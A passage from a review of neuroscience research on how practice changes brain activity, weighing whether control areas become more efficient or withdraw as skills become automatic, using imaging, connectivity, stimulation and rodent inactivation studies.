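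Activity in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, on the lower outer surface of the frontal lobes, fell during the first week, while the movement still needed attention, and did not reliably fall further in the second. The supplementary motor area became less active only in the second week, as the interference between the two tasks was disappearing. Activity in the primary motor cortex rose and then returned to its starting level, while part of the striatum and the front of the cerebellum remained more active than before training. These changes are unlikely to come from moving faster or further, because the metronome fixed the pace and the size of the movements stayed the same.

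With only 11 people, the exact order of events is uncertain. Still, the results agree with the experiments on shorter practice that control areas can become much less active before a skill passes the behavioural tests for automatic processing. This matters for the choice between efficiency and withdrawal, because it makes a fall in prefrontal activity a poor marker of when control is no longer necessary.

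### When activity rises

Some studies have found more activity in control areas after practice. Olesen and colleagues reported increases in frontal and parietal areas after working-memory training that got harder as people improved. Kelly and Garavan note that performance never levelled off during this training. This is probably the best explanation for the increases, since the task continued to require control.

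They also suggest that activity might have fallen if training had gone on longer. Hempel and colleagues had seen activity rise and then fall over four weeks of practice on the n-back task, and in Olesen's data activity was slightly lower in the last scan than in the one before it. But according to Vartanian and colleagues, a 2010 review by Klingberg described nearly the reverse pattern. Training for less than three hours had produced falls, and longer training had produced a mixture of falls and rises, which Klingberg attributed to growing memory capacity. Because the order of these changes is in dispute, researchers cannot safely dismiss an unexpected result by saying that the scan came too soon.

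A new strategy can also raise brain activity. *Practice effects in the brain* (Jolles, Grol and colleagues, 2010) cites work by Bor and Owen on chunking. Chunking means grouping items into larger units, such as remembering 1, 9, 4, 5 as a year. It can increase frontal and parietal activity even though it makes the task easier. Someone who learns to chunk has found a better use for control, and neither the efficiency account nor the withdrawal account describes this well.

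Kelly and Garavan report that when Jueptner and colleagues asked people to pay attention to a movement they had overlearned, prefrontal areas became active again. These people could already perform the movement without that attention, so activity in a control area during a practised task is not enough to show that the task needs that area.

### Missing controls and short training

A second scan differs from the first even for someone who has not practised in between, because the person knows the instructions, has been in the scanner before and is less likely to be anxious. To measure this effect, Jolles and colleagues included 14 people who had only the two scanning sessions, alongside 15 who also practised a working-memory task about three times a week for six weeks. The task was to memorize a series of pictures and then keep them in mind in the same order or reverse the order.

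The changes between scans in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on both sides and the left superior parietal cortex were not specific to the practice group. Without the second group, the researchers could easily have mistaken an effect of having done the task once before for an effect of six weeks of training. The practice group did show increased activity in the striatum when reversing the pictures, and in the default network when keeping them in order. The task used a new sequence of pictures on every trial, so people had little chance to learn fixed responses. A task with a consistent mapping might have given a different result.

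Only 10 of the 38 studies that Patel and colleagues pooled used a controlled design for their brain scans. In five of these, activity changed differently in the trained and untrained groups, and in two others the untrained group showed no significant change. Patel and colleagues conclude that repeated scanning is unlikely to explain most of their findings. They may be right, but the other 28 studies lacked the controlled scans needed to check this. Nearly all the groups also had only 6 to 17 people. With samples this small, it is easy to miss a real change, and chance strongly affects which areas pass the threshold.

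Faster responses also complicate the comparison, because they shorten the activity in each trial and, if people set their own pace, may raise the number of trials per minute. Some experimenters avoid this by fixing the pace and measuring improvement in accuracy instead, as in the wrist experiment. Scans can also leave out the area that takes over. Kelly and Garavan cite a mirror-reading study in which Kassubek and colleagues found less activity in the spatial pathway after training. The scans did not cover the temporal lobes, so they could not have shown the rise in the object-recognition pathway that Poldrack's group reported.

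For understanding automatic skills, though, the most serious limit is probably the shortage of long-term data. Of the 32 working-memory studies in Vartanian and colleagues' meta-analysis, nine trained people in a single session of 12 to 45 minutes. Two others used more than 100 sessions of unreported length. The longest programmes among the rest totalled roughly 20 hours. A touch typist may type for that long in a few weeks and continue for decades.

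Comparisons between experts and other people provide some evidence about the effects of years of practice. Neumann, Lotze and Eickhoff combined studies of experts in fields including chess, mental calculation and music, and Vartanian and colleagues report that experts showed higher activity more often than lower activity. Years of practice might raise activity again. But experts may also have differed from other people before they began, and a chess master looking at a position probably considers things that a beginner does not see. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to scan the same people repeatedly over years as they do the same task.

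## Studies of timing, activity patterns and connectivity

Researchers often explain lower activity after practice by saying that the brain has become more efficient. Poldrack (2014), in *Is “efficiency” a useful concept in cognitive neuroscience?*, objected that this only redescribes the data, because people call an area efficient when it is less active while the person does just as well. To explain the lower activity, researchers would have to describe what the neurons now do differently.

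Vartanian and colleagues apply a strict version of this argument to working-memory training. They would speak of neural efficiency only if the neurons did the same computation for the same time and at the same intensity, but used less energy. A fall in the BOLD signal cannot establish that on its own. The efficiency account of practised skills is looser and allows for several mechanisms. These lead to different predictions from one another and from withdrawal:

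- If neurons fire as strongly as before but for less time, the signal should follow response time from trial to trial, and recordings with millisecond timing should show the activity ending sooner.
- If fewer neurons fire for each stimulus (a sparser code), the average signal should fall, but the pattern of activity should still distinguish one stimulus or response from another, perhaps better than before.
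- If people put in less effort or stop checking their answers, the signal should fall most where they used to be unsure, and should return when they have a reason to check again.
- If a different circuit has taken over, as the withdrawal account holds, another area should carry the information needed for the response, early enough to guide it. The control area should lose that information or become less closely linked to the areas doing the task.

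Pernet (2014), in *Re-interpreting BOLD signal activation levels*, discusses how to test most of these possibilities, along with another from Poldrack's article. The same neural firing could use a different amount of energy or draw a different amount of blood, for example because neurons release more or less transmitter. This is mainly a problem for comparisons between children and adults. It seems less likely to matter when the same adults are scanned a few weeks apart, although Pernet points out that astrocytes, which help control blood flow, also play a part in learning.

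People may also change how they do the task. Pernet and his colleagues used questionnaires to separate people who could easily picture objects in their minds from people who could not, then had both groups rotate objects mentally. Activity in premotor cortex varied with the angle of rotation only in the people who could easily picture objects. If someone switched strategies between two scans, the change in premotor activity would look like an effect of practice.

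### Shorter decisions

Suppose an area is active only during a decision, and practice shortens the decision from 900 to 600 milliseconds. The BOLD signal would fall by about a third even though the firing rate stayed the same. A drop in firing rate from 20 to 13.3 spikes per second over the full 900 milliseconds would look much the same in a scan.

The response time may fall by less than a third. If seeing the stimulus and pressing the button take another 300 milliseconds, the response time falls by a quarter, from 1,200 to 900 milliseconds.

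This ambiguity applies to short trials. Yarkoni writes in *time-on-task effects in fMRI research* that once trials last about four seconds or more, the signal has time to level off, so researchers can fairly easily tell longer activity from stronger activity. Most experiments use much shorter trials. Yarkoni and his colleagues searched five existing datasets, with different tasks and scanners, for areas where the signal varied with response time in all five. In the frontal areas they found, including the medial frontal cortex, slower responses went with a stronger signal, whatever the task.

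Few researchers have adjusted for this. Yarkoni cites a review of 170 imaging studies by Grinband and colleagues, which found that 82% of the event-related studies involving a decision recorded response times, but only 9% used them in the statistical model of brain activity. Poldrack's later talk, *Improving the validity of brain-behavior associations*, called this the response time paradox. Psychologists design tasks to produce differences in response time, so nearly every comparison between tasks contains one, and that difference can confound comparisons of brain activity. The problem is especially serious in research on practice, because getting faster is the most reliable effect of practice.

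Some studies show how closely faster responses and lower activity are linked. In *Repeated Working Memory Training Improves Task Performance and Neural Efficiency*, people with multiple sclerosis and healthy volunteers did the n-back task for an hour a day on four days. Activity in the right medial frontal gyrus fell more in people whose responses had sped up more, with a correlation of 0.35. The correlations for the right superior frontal gyrus were 0.37 and 0.49. These correlations account for 12% to 24% of the variation between people, which is less than the example above would suggest if shorter processing fully explained the drop in activity. However, changes between two scans are noisy, and noise weakens correlations.

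Researchers can control for duration by comparing trials of the same length. If duration explains everything, decisions that happened to take 600 milliseconds before practice should produce the same signal as typical 600-millisecond decisions afterwards. But people might respond faster because they no longer need the control area, in which case adjusting for response time could remove part of the effect that the withdrawal account predicts. Yarkoni sensibly recommends analysing the data both with and without the adjustment, but a result that disappears after adjustment still fits either account.

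Pernet ran a simulation to test whether the shape of the BOLD response could show if neural activity had changed in intensity or in duration. He created one signal for each kind of change and compared several statistical models. The best model for both signals included the average response time, the variation between trials and some freedom in the shape of the response. The shape gave some hint of which change had occurred. To separate the two properly, he would add electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, or magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields.

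*Locating neural transfer effects of n-back training on the central executive* describes a review by Constantinidis and Klingberg, who compared working-memory training in monkeys and people. In single-neuron recordings from monkeys, training made prefrontal neurons more active, while the BOLD signal in people fell. The increases were in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex and the decreases in the dorsolateral part, so the results do not directly contradict each other. They do make it risky to assume that training reduces prefrontal activity.

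### Training two tasks together

Dux and colleagues (2009) used the timing of the BOLD response to study how people learn to do two tasks at once. Before training, the lateral prefrontal cortex took part in both tasks. After training, it processed them faster, so it could deal with the two in quick succession. The researchers did not find that practice sent the tasks around this region or divided its neurons into a separate group for each task. Stefani and colleagues list this among the studies in which practice shortens a stage of processing. The efficiency account would also predict this result.

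Garner and Dux (2015) came to a different conclusion with 100 people. In one task, participants pressed a button with one hand to show whether a shape was smooth or spiky. In the other, they used the other hand to show which of two sounds had played. Half of them practised for 3,024 trials over three sessions, split equally between the shape alone, the sound alone and both together. The other half spent the same number of trials searching for a letter T among rotated Ls. The extra time needed to do both tasks together fell by 293 milliseconds in the first group and by 79 in the second.

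The dual-task cost tended to fall more in people whose activity patterns for the two tasks became easier to distinguish. This relationship appeared in three areas: the intraparietal sulcus, the putamen (part of the striatum) and the pre-supplementary motor area, which helps to settle competition between planned actions. Garner and Dux concluded that practice reduces competition between tasks within the same system, instead of moving the tasks out of it. Dux's earlier study also found that control areas stay involved, but reached a different conclusion about whether the tasks separate.

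Garner, Garrido and Dux (2020) analysed the same scans further in *Cognitive Capacity Limits Are Remediated by Practice-Induced Plasticity between the Putamen* and tried to find out which connections change. They used dynamic causal modelling. Roughly, the researcher specifies which regions influence one another, and equations predict the BOLD signal that such a network would produce. The researcher then compares many versions of the model, each allowing the experiment to alter different connections, to see which predict the real signal best. For the effect of multitasking before practice, Garner and colleagues compared 126 models of the three areas, using data from 98 of the 100 people.

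Doing both tasks at once changed the influence of the putamen on the pre-supplementary motor area. The evidence was clear in the right hemisphere and just short of the strict threshold in the left. The researchers propose that people struggle with two tasks partly because the striatum is limited in how fast it can excite the correct responses in the cortex, and that practice eases this limit.

The evidence about practice is harder to interpret. On dual-task trials, the putamen's influence in the left hemisphere increased in both groups, but more in the group that had practised the letter search. In the right hemisphere, the increase was reliable only in the search group. Garner and colleagues suggest that the influence first rises with practice and later falls, and that the search group was still at the early stage because it had done the tasks only twice in the scanner. This would explain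 the results, but nobody scanned the practice group halfway through its training to check. Simple correlations between the areas did not change reliably on dual-task trials, although the researchers note that correlations and causal models measure different things.

The choice of areas also limits what this analysis can show about withdrawal. An area was included only if it responded to both tasks before practice, so the analysis would have missed any area that became involved only after practice. And the models contain no lateral prefrontal region, so they cannot show whether the region that Dux and colleagues studied in 2009 still matters.

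### Sorting cars

The best human brain imaging evidence for withdrawal comes from a much longer experiment. Cox, Scholl and colleagues (2025), in *Extensive experience remodels neural task circuitry to increase automaticity of categorization*, had people use an app to sort computer-generated pictures of cars into two categories. The cars were blends of one another, and the categories meant nothing outside the experiment. The researchers recorded brain activity after about four hours of training in the first week, and again after about 16 more hours over at least four more weeks. By then, each person had completed about 30,000 trials.

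The researchers used rapid adaptation to test what a brain area represents. Neurons respond less to a picture if another picture has just activated them. An experimenter can therefore show pairs of cars that differ equally in shape, some from the same category and some from different categories. An area that represents only shape should respond equally to both kinds of pair, while an area that represents category should respond more strongly when the second car comes from a different category than the first.

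At the first recording, areas on the underside of the occipital and temporal lobes were sensitive to the shape of the cars. After the long training, they had become sensitive to category. Their activity was also less correlated with that of the prefrontal cortex and more correlated with that of motor areas. Lehigh University's *The Brain's Shortcut to Mastering New Skills* adds that the EEG showed category-related activity less than 200 milliseconds after a picture appeared. Participants also sorted cars while watching coloured disks at the edge of the screen. Those whose temporal areas had disconnected more from the prefrontal cortex had improved more at doing both tasks together.

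These findings fit the prediction for a different circuit unusually well, because another area gains the information, has it early, and becomes less closely tied to the control area. Shorter processing in the prefrontal cortex would not explain why a visual area starts to represent an arbitrary category. The two recordings are also more useful than the usual comparison of experts with novices. In *Georgetown Researchers Show How Brain Rewires Itself To Enable True Multitasking*, Georgetown University's June 2026 announcement of the full publication, Cox says that earlier studies of bird and car experts had examined them only after they became experts.

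But the sample was only 11 adults, according to Particle.news' *Extensive Practice Rewires Brain to Enable True Multitasking*, and ScienceAlert's *Your brain really can learn to multitask and scientists just revealed how* says the result needs replication in bigger groups. In a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A true correlation of 0.3 would usually miss that threshold, and would look at least twice as large when it did reach it. The link between disconnection and multitasking is therefore much less certain than the improvement in people's performance.

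The measurements don't fully support Lehigh University's description of the visual areas as doing the task without needing the prefrontal cortex. A weaker correlation between two areas shows only that their activity varies together less. The early EEG signal makes it unlikely that the prefrontal cortex works out the category first and sends it back to the visual areas, but the prefrontal cortex could still help to turn the category into a button press or keep the person on task.

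Independent work supports the change in the temporal lobe. *Extensive training leads to temporal and spatial shifts of cortical activity* combined adaptation with MEG and found that category signals shifted in timing and location between initial and extended learning. In monkeys learning to tell cats from dogs, *Enhanced neural plasticity in monkey TE compared to TEO during learning* found that category became easier to decode from TE, an area towards the front of the temporal lobe, but not from its neighbour TEO. Decoding in TE also tended to be better when the animal performed better, though in a further test with one monkey, which took a few days, the evidence for this was only just above chance. If category information can appear in the temporal cortex this early, its presence is weak evidence that a task has become automatic, and the weaker link to the prefrontal cortex is the more informative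 part of the car experiment.

### Patterns for finger sequences

Finger sequences offer a test of the sparser code. Wiestler and Diedrichsen (2013) scanned people as they played practised and unpractised sequences of key presses. The researchers could tell the practised sequences apart from activity patterns in motor areas more reliably than the unpractised ones, especially in the supplementary motor area, even though average activity had not risen. An area can therefore hold more distinct information about a skill without looking more active, as one would expect from Poldrack's argument.

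Later studies confirm part of this. Berlot, Popp and Diedrichsen (2020) preregistered their analyses and scanned people four times over five weeks of training. In premotor and parietal areas, activity fell more for practised than for unpractised sequences, and activity patterns changed early and then settled. They found no change in the primary motor cortex.

In *Cortical changes during the learning of sequences of simultaneous finger presses*, Garzón, Helms and colleagues (2023) used movements that were harder to learn. People played sequences of five "chords" with the left hand, pressing up to four buttons at once. Each week for six weeks, the researchers scanned 33 people who practised at home and 30 who did not. In the scanner, everyone had to play one chord every 0.7 seconds, so practised sequences were not played faster. Activity in premotor and parietal areas still fell for these sequences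 compared with sequences that the same people had not practised. In similar areas, the activity patterns for practised sequences became less like those for unpractised ones, but the primary areas again showed no change.

However, practised sequences did not become reliably easier to tell from one another, whereas Wiestler and Diedrichsen's main finding was that they did. The pattern studies therefore support a change in what premotor and parietal areas represent, but their evidence that practice makes each sequence's representation more distinct is mixed. The fixed pace also does not entirely rule out shorter processing, because each sequence came with three preparatory beats, and a person who knew it well could have finished planning it earlier in those 2.1 seconds.

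Most of the change is in areas that select and plan movements. This agrees with Garzón and colleagues' description of ordinary sequence learning as mostly choosing familiar movements quickly and in the right order.

### Links between areas

Several studies have tested whether practised tasks separate from the control network as a whole. In *Learning-induced autonomy of sensorimotor systems*, Bassett, Yang and colleagues (2015) had people practise finger sequences for six weeks and tracked which brain areas rose and fell in activity together during scans. Visual and motor systems became more independent as people learned. Activity in frontal and cingulate control areas became less coordinated with the rest of the brain, and people who showed more of this change learned faster.

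In the sequence task, as in the car experiment, practice apparently loosened the connection with control areas. However, the visual and motor systems became less closely linked in the sequence task and more closely linked in the car task. A likely reason is that someone who knows a finger sequence can play it from memory, whereas someone sorting cars has to look at every picture.

Working-memory training tends to change connectivity differently. Thompson, Waskom and Gabrieli (2016), in *Intensive Working Memory Training Produces Functional Changes in Large-Scale Fronto-Parietal Networks*, trained people on a dual n-back task, in which they compared sights and sounds with earlier ones. Links within and between two frontoparietal networks became stronger at high memory loads, and people with larger increases improved more. This is almost the reverse of the car experiment, where weaker links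 went with better performance.

Finc and colleagues (2020) found more mixed results over six weeks of dual n-back training. The whole brain divided more clearly into separate networks, as Bassett and colleagues' results might suggest. But the links between the frontoparietal and default networks did not change steadily in one direction, so the control network was not simply disconnecting. In Yeon and colleagues' brief experiment, activity fell within minutes while correlations between control areas rose slightly, which also shows that an area can become less active without becoming less connected.

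### Amount of practice and type of task

The amount of practice could explain part of the disagreement. Yeon's participants did 60 trials on each variant of a task, while the practice group in Garner and Dux's dual-task study did about 3,000. The car experiment's first recording came after 6,000 trials, according to Lehigh University, and its second after more than 30,000. All the training in the dual-task study was therefore shorter than what Cox and colleagues treated as initial learning. If control areas disengage from a task only after several thousand more trials, both teams could be right about the stage they studied.

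But hours of practice cannot explain everything. Dual n-back training can last for weeks, as the car training did, yet it strengthened links within the control network instead of weakening them. Shiffrin and Schneider's work suggests that this may be because the tasks differ in consistency. A given car always belongs to the same category and a practised sequence always requires the same movements, so the brain can store the response. The n-back task does not allow this, and the training usually gets harder as people improve, as it did in Olesen's study. Withdrawal of the control network may require both a consistent mapping and a great deal of practice.

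Reviews of training in older people and patients suggest that the type of task may have a similar effect. *The Effects of Cognitive Training on Brain Network Activity and Connectivity* found that activity fell in three of four studies that trained a single mental ability and rose in all four that trained several. Varied training may give people less opportunity to store fixed responses. This is weak evidence about healthy learners, because there were only eight studies and most were of ageing or diseased brains.

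Differences between consistent tasks may also shrink with practice. Hélie, Waldschmidt and Ashby (2010) compared categories defined by a simple rule with categories that require combining features in a way that is hard to put into words. The two kinds seem to depend on different brain systems at first. After long practice, a second task that occupied control processes did not interfere with either. Hélie and colleagues see this as a sign that both come to rely on a common pathway. On that view, whether the response stays the same matters much more late in practice than how people originally worked it out.

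The studies that disagree also used different measurements and looked at different brain areas, so comparing them cannot show which factor explains the disagreement. A direct test would be to train the same people for 30,000 trials with both a consistent and a varied mapping, keep the difficulty similar, and scan them at several points during training. If mapping explains the disagreement, the links between control areas and the other areas involved in the task should weaken only with the consistent mapping, and mostly after the first few thousand trials.

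## Stimulation and inactivation experiments

A brain scan can show that a control area is active during a practised task, but not whether the task depends on it. To test that, experimenters have to disrupt the area and measure performance, which should get worse if the efficiency account is right but not if the withdrawal account is right.

In people, researchers can use transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the scalp produces brief magnetic pulses. These set off currents in the cortex underneath and add noise to its signals. In animals, researchers can destroy an area or silence it for a few seconds. To silence it, they genetically alter its inhibitory neurons to respond to light, then shine light on them so that they suppress neighbouring neurons.

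The results still need careful interpretation. Performance may fall because the disturbance has spread to areas that rely on signals from the disturbed one. It may stay the same because the disturbance was too weak or because other areas compensated. Permanent damage, unlike silencing an area for a few seconds, also gives the brain time to reorganize.

### Magnetic stimulation after 25 minutes of practice

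In *fMRI Guided rTMS Evidence for Reduced Left Prefrontal Involvement after Task Practice*, Jansma, van Raalten and colleagues (2013) applied this test to the memory task from their earlier scanning studies. Nineteen people memorized sets of five consonants, then pressed one button if a test letter belonged to the set (a target) and another if it did not. Before each session, they practised with a single set for about 25 minutes, or 500 test letters. The session then mixed blocks using this set with blocks using new ones.

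The researchers scanned each person to find the points in the left prefrontal and left parietal cortex that responded most to new sets. Both points were less active with the practised set. In two later sessions, one for each point, they gave five pulses 100 milliseconds apart, starting 50 milliseconds after each test letter appeared. They also used a sham coil for comparison.

Prefrontal stimulation made people miss more targets, and the effect was larger with new sets than with the practised one (p = 0.008). Parietal stimulation also made them miss more targets, but the effect did not differ reliably between new and practised sets (p = 0.65). Stimulation at either site did not change response times or accuracy on letters outside the set.

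If the pulses had made it harder to see the letter, pay attention or press the button, people should have made more mistakes on non-targets too. Jansma and colleagues suggest that prefrontal stimulation briefly blocked access to the memorized set, so people mistook targets for letters outside it. After practice, people could respond without consulting the set, either because they had linked each letter to a response or because they had come to see the five letters as a category. The task cannot distinguish between these explanations. Participants could tell the real coil from the sham one, but if their expectations had caused the errors, they should probably have made more errors on non-targets as well.

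A more serious worry is that people were already more accurate with the practised set, and the same disruption causes fewer errors when accuracy is close to 100%. Suppose that with the sham coil people detect 85% of new targets and 97% of practised ones, and that prefrontal stimulation lowers the figure for new targets to 75%. The odds of detecting a new target then fall by almost half, from 5.7:1 to 3:1. If the odds for practised targets fall by the same proportion, accuracy drops only from 97% to 94.5%. Because the researchers analysed the proportion of correct responses, their test would treat the drops of 10 and 2.5 percentage points as different effects, although the disruption is equally strong in terms of odds.

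The parietal result counts somewhat against this explanation. Parietal stimulation had a similar effect on practised and new targets, so accuracy on the practised ones had at least some room to fall. But the effect was small, so it could have appeared even if accuracy had little room to fall. A better test would make the practised blocks harder, perhaps by showing the letters more briefly, until people were equally accurate on both kinds of block with the sham coil.

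Even without a ceiling effect, the result would not quite rule out the possibility that practice only made the original process more efficient. Jansma and colleagues argue that, in that case, stimulation should interfere with the process about as much as before. But a more efficient process may also resist noise better. If the prefrontal cortex holds a familiar set more firmly, it could be doing the same job and still be harder to disrupt.

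### Motor cortex in rats and mice

The clearest evidence that a skill can stop needing a cortical area comes from experiments on the motor cortex in rodents. These experiments show that a skill's dependence on cortex can change with practice, but they do not show that control areas become less involved, because the motor cortex is not part of the frontoparietal control network.

Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015), in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, trained rats to make precisely timed movements that did not require dexterity. The rats needed the motor cortex to learn the skill, but once they had learned it, they could perform it without any input from that area. Bence Ölveczky, one of the researchers, had previously assumed, like nearly everyone else in the field, that such learned movements originate in the motor cortex, according to Harvard Gazette's *Creatures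 of habit* (2015). In a lecture on the work, Ölveczky (2015) compared training in 11 rats with damage to the motor cortex and 15 intact rats, and concluded that rats need the area to acquire the skill.

The striatum probably plays a large part in storing such skills. *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum* reports that no rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum mastered a similar task in 30,000 trials. Learning also required the neurons that connect the motor cortex to this region. The motor cortex may therefore help train deeper brain circuits, a role similar to the scaffolding that Petersen and colleagues proposed for control areas.

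Kawai's rats had time to recover after their lesions, so their brains might have found a new way to produce the movement. Temporary silencing avoids this problem. Hwang, Dahlen and colleagues (2019), in *Disengagement of motor cortex from movement control during long-term learning*, trained mice every day for 60 days to push a joystick into a target zone after a tone. They silenced the motor cortex in both hemispheres on about 12% of trials, at three stages of training:

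- On days 4 to 8, the mice often failed to move at all, and when they did move, they usually missed the target. Some lost their grip on the joystick.
- On days 20 to 25, by which time the average mouse had reached its final level of skill, silencing still reduced the success rate.
- On days 61 to 69, it caused no significant impairment, and the mice hit the target on almost all trials.

The mice still depended on the motor cortex after they had stopped improving, so measuring only their performance would have missed the change. Mice that had drunk their fill stopped working for water, and mice that stopped receiving rewards soon responded less, so the movement had not become a habit. A skill can apparently become independent of the motor cortex and still depend on the animal's goals.

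To test whether the amount of practice was responsible, Hwang, Dahlen and colleagues trained mice to push the joystick forward or down, depending on a visual cue (*Disengagement of Motor Cortex during Long-Term Learning*, 2021). The mice practised the two movements about equally often, roughly 3,400 and 3,300 times, but most became more consistent at one of them. Silencing the motor cortex in ten trained mice impaired the less consistent movement more. When they attempted it, the mice took longer to reach the target and more often went to the wrong one, usually by making the more consistent movement instead.

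The number of repetitions therefore does not fully determine how much a movement depends on the motor cortex. Consistency may make a movement independent of the motor cortex, or steadier circuits may take over and make the movement consistent. The researchers measured consistency but did not control it, so the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. Even the better-learned movement still depended partly on the motor cortex. Silencing this area made the mice more likely to start too early or fail to reach any target, whichever movement the cue called for.

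Skills that demand dexterity or flexibility may never become independent of the motor cortex. *Task-specific modulation of corticospinal neuron activity during motor learning in mice* notes that rodents can press a lever without the motor cortex, but that silencing it still disrupts complex reaching movements after training. *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution* (Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues, 2024) compared rats that had practised a single three-step sequence with rats that followed changing cues, and concluded that the motor cortex's role depends on how flexible the animal has to be. Shiffrin and Schneider's distinction between consistent and varied mapping seems to matter here too.

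### The effect of earlier training

Arlt, Barroso-Luque and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive experience alters cortical involvement in goal-directed navigation*, found that whether an animal can perform a simple, consistent task it knows well without a given cortical area depends on what else it has learned.

The mice ran on a treadmill through a Y-shaped virtual maze. In the simple task, horizontal bars on the walls meant the reward was on the left, and vertical bars meant it was on the right. Some mice learned only this task. Others first became experts at a harder version, in which either the bars disappeared partway through the maze or the rule reversed several times in a session. These mice then switched permanently to the simple task, where the bars had a meaning they already knew.

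On some trials, the researchers silenced the posterior parietal cortex, which helps to turn what an animal sees into a plan of movement, or the retrosplenial cortex, which supports navigation and spatial memory. The table gives the percentage of correct choices in the simple task with each area silenced. Guessing would give 50%.

| Earlier training | Parietal cortex silenced | Retrosplenial cortex silenced |
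|---|---|---|
| Simple task only | 90% | 77% |
| Task with a delay | 67% | 62% |
| Task with changing rules | 67% | 61% |

Without silencing, all three groups did the simple task equally well, so the experienced mice were not struggling with it. After two weeks, the experienced mice still needed the parietal cortex. The effect of silencing the retrosplenial cortex also lasted two weeks in mice trained with a delay, but in those trained with changing rules it was greatest in the first week. Arlt and colleagues also tested an even easier task, in which mice ran towards a visible target. Silencing reduced performance only slightly, whatever the mice had learned before, so the harder training had not made these areas essential for every task.

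The harder tasks probably led the mice to develop a solution that used these areas, and they kept using it when an easier one would have been enough. Recordings from other mice that had learned the changing rules fit this idea. In the simple task, neurons in both areas were more active than in mice without that experience, and their activity better distinguished the two kinds of trial. The experienced mice already made very few errors, so they may have had little reason to change their method.

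The experiment used only four or five mice per group, and two weeks of practice is short compared with the two months Hwang's mice needed. With longer practice on the simple task, the parietal cortex might have become dispensable. The regions tested also correspond only loosely to the human control network, particularly the retrosplenial cortex, which is not part of that network.

Experience can make a brain area either more or less important for a task. Arlt and colleagues cite two experiments on a motion-sensitive visual area in monkeys. Monkeys trained to judge fine differences in depth no longer needed this area to judge coarse ones, but monkeys trained on moving dots came to need it to judge the motion of striped patterns. It is therefore unsafe to assume that practice always moves a task away from the cortex.

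### Stimulation during training

Weak electrical stimulation can improve performance. Transcranial direct current stimulation passes a small current between electrodes on the scalp, making the neurons underneath somewhat more or less excitable. *Improved multitasking following prefrontal tDCS* (2013) reported a lower dual-task cost after a current meant to inhibit the left posterior lateral prefrontal cortex, but not after a current meant to excite it or after sham stimulation. This suggests that the area influences how well people do two tasks at once. But it is odd that people did better when an area they supposedly need was inhibited, so we can't infer much from this result about how much they depend on it.

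In *Stimulating prefrontal cortex facilitates training transfer by increasing representational overlap*, Wards, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2024) combined this kind of stimulation with practice. They divided 178 people into five groups, four of which spent four days learning to respond to coloured circles and tones, separately and together. Stimulation did not help people with the trained tasks, but it did help with a visual search they had not practised. Compared with the sham group, people who received 1 milliampere over the left or right prefrontal cortex became faster at finding a letter T among Ls, at least in the larger displays. With the largest display, the benefit was still present a month later.

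The researchers also measured how well brain activity distinguished the two trained tasks. In the group with left-sided stimulation, people whose activity patterns for the two tasks became more alike tended to improve more at visual search. These correlations were found in parietal, orbitofrontal and cerebellar areas, with strengths from about 0.45 to 0.58. Wards and colleagues infer that overlap between the tasks' activity patterns helps learning transfer, which fits theories that such overlap makes learning easier but multitasking harder.

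The title of their paper overstates this evidence, which supports the benefit for visual search better than the explanation for it. Stimulation on the right also improved visual search, but the researchers found no comparable link with overlap in that group. They tested 41 brain regions, and the results held only partly when they changed the size of the regions. Changes in overlap also did not predict how much the dual-task cost fell with training, although Garner and Dux had reported such a relationship in 2015.

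### Withdrawal and efficiency by region

The magnetic stimulation results suggest that the left prefrontal cortex at least partly withdraws from the task with practice, unless the ceiling effect explains them. Withdrawal after only 500 test letters is surprising, because the car-sorting experiment found weaker links with the prefrontal cortex only after tens of thousands of trials. It may happen this quickly because people using a practised set soon no longer have to hold new letters in mind. Consistent with this, activity in van Raalten's scans fell mainly while people were memorizing. The prefrontal cortex could stop being needed for this part of the task within half an hour but still contribute to other parts, or to other tasks, for much longer.

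The parietal cortex may have become more efficient. Its activity fell about as clearly as prefrontal activity, but stimulating it still caused errors on practised targets, and Jansma and colleagues suggest that it remained just as involved. If so, similar falls in the BOLD signal reflected different changes in the two areas. The evidence is weak, though, because the parietal effect was small and the stimulated points varied widely between people. The researchers also analysed the areas separately, and a reliable change in one but not the other does not establish a difference between them.

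Withdrawal is much better established for the motor cortex, at least for simple movements that rodents have practised for weeks. None of these experiments disturbed the human cingulate or insular areas, and none of the human experiments tested a skill after thousands of trials. Stimulating the prefrontal cortex of people who had sorted cars for 30,000 trials would test the withdrawal account far more directly than the weaker correlations in their scans do.

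## Experiments that disrupt a practised skill

An experimenter can disturb the task instead of the brain, for example by changing a rule or asking people to watch their own movements. If slow, deliberate control comes back, the brain must have kept it available. Its return is unsurprising on the efficiency account, but on the withdrawal account the control areas have to re-enter the task, so something must signal that they are needed.

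Theories of control used to explain little about that signal. In *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) objected that most such theories treated control as a small person inside the head who "just knows" when to intervene. They asked what triggers control, what adjusts its strength during a task, and what lets it withdraw as the task becomes automatic.

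### A changed rule

Shiffrin and Schneider trained four people to detect consonants, then swapped the targets and distractors after 2,100 trials with the same targets. The researchers told the participants about the swap and slowed the frames back to 200 milliseconds, but the participants still detected fewer targets than they had as beginners. They had originally needed about 900 trials to detect 90% of the targets, and they now needed about 2,100 to reach that level again.

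After the targets and distractors were swapped, participants tried various methods and ended up rehearsing the memorized letters again, as they had in the first few hundred trials. Controlled search returned, but it worked worse than a beginner's. Shiffrin and Schneider's explanation is that the old targets, now distractors, still drew attention, so people checked them first. In a separate experiment, people were much more likely to miss a real target when a former target appeared at the same time in a position they had to ignore.

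Another group of participants had done roughly 20,000 trials in earlier experiments, some looking for digits among consonants and others for consonants among digits. They all predicted that swapping targets and distractors would make no difference. But after the swap, their chance of detecting both targets in a two-target trial fell from about 80% to 20%, and it barely recovered over the next 1,584 trials.

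The same people searched as well as before with varied mapping, where they now looked for digits among digits instead of consonants among consonants, or the reverse. The targets and distractors all came from the same set, either former targets or former distractors, so neither drew more attention than the other. Long practice had therefore left controlled search intact, and the trained habit caused the difficulty after the swap by interfering with it. However, these people had been doing varied-mapping trials all along, so the experiment does not show whether controlled search would survive 20,000 trials without use.

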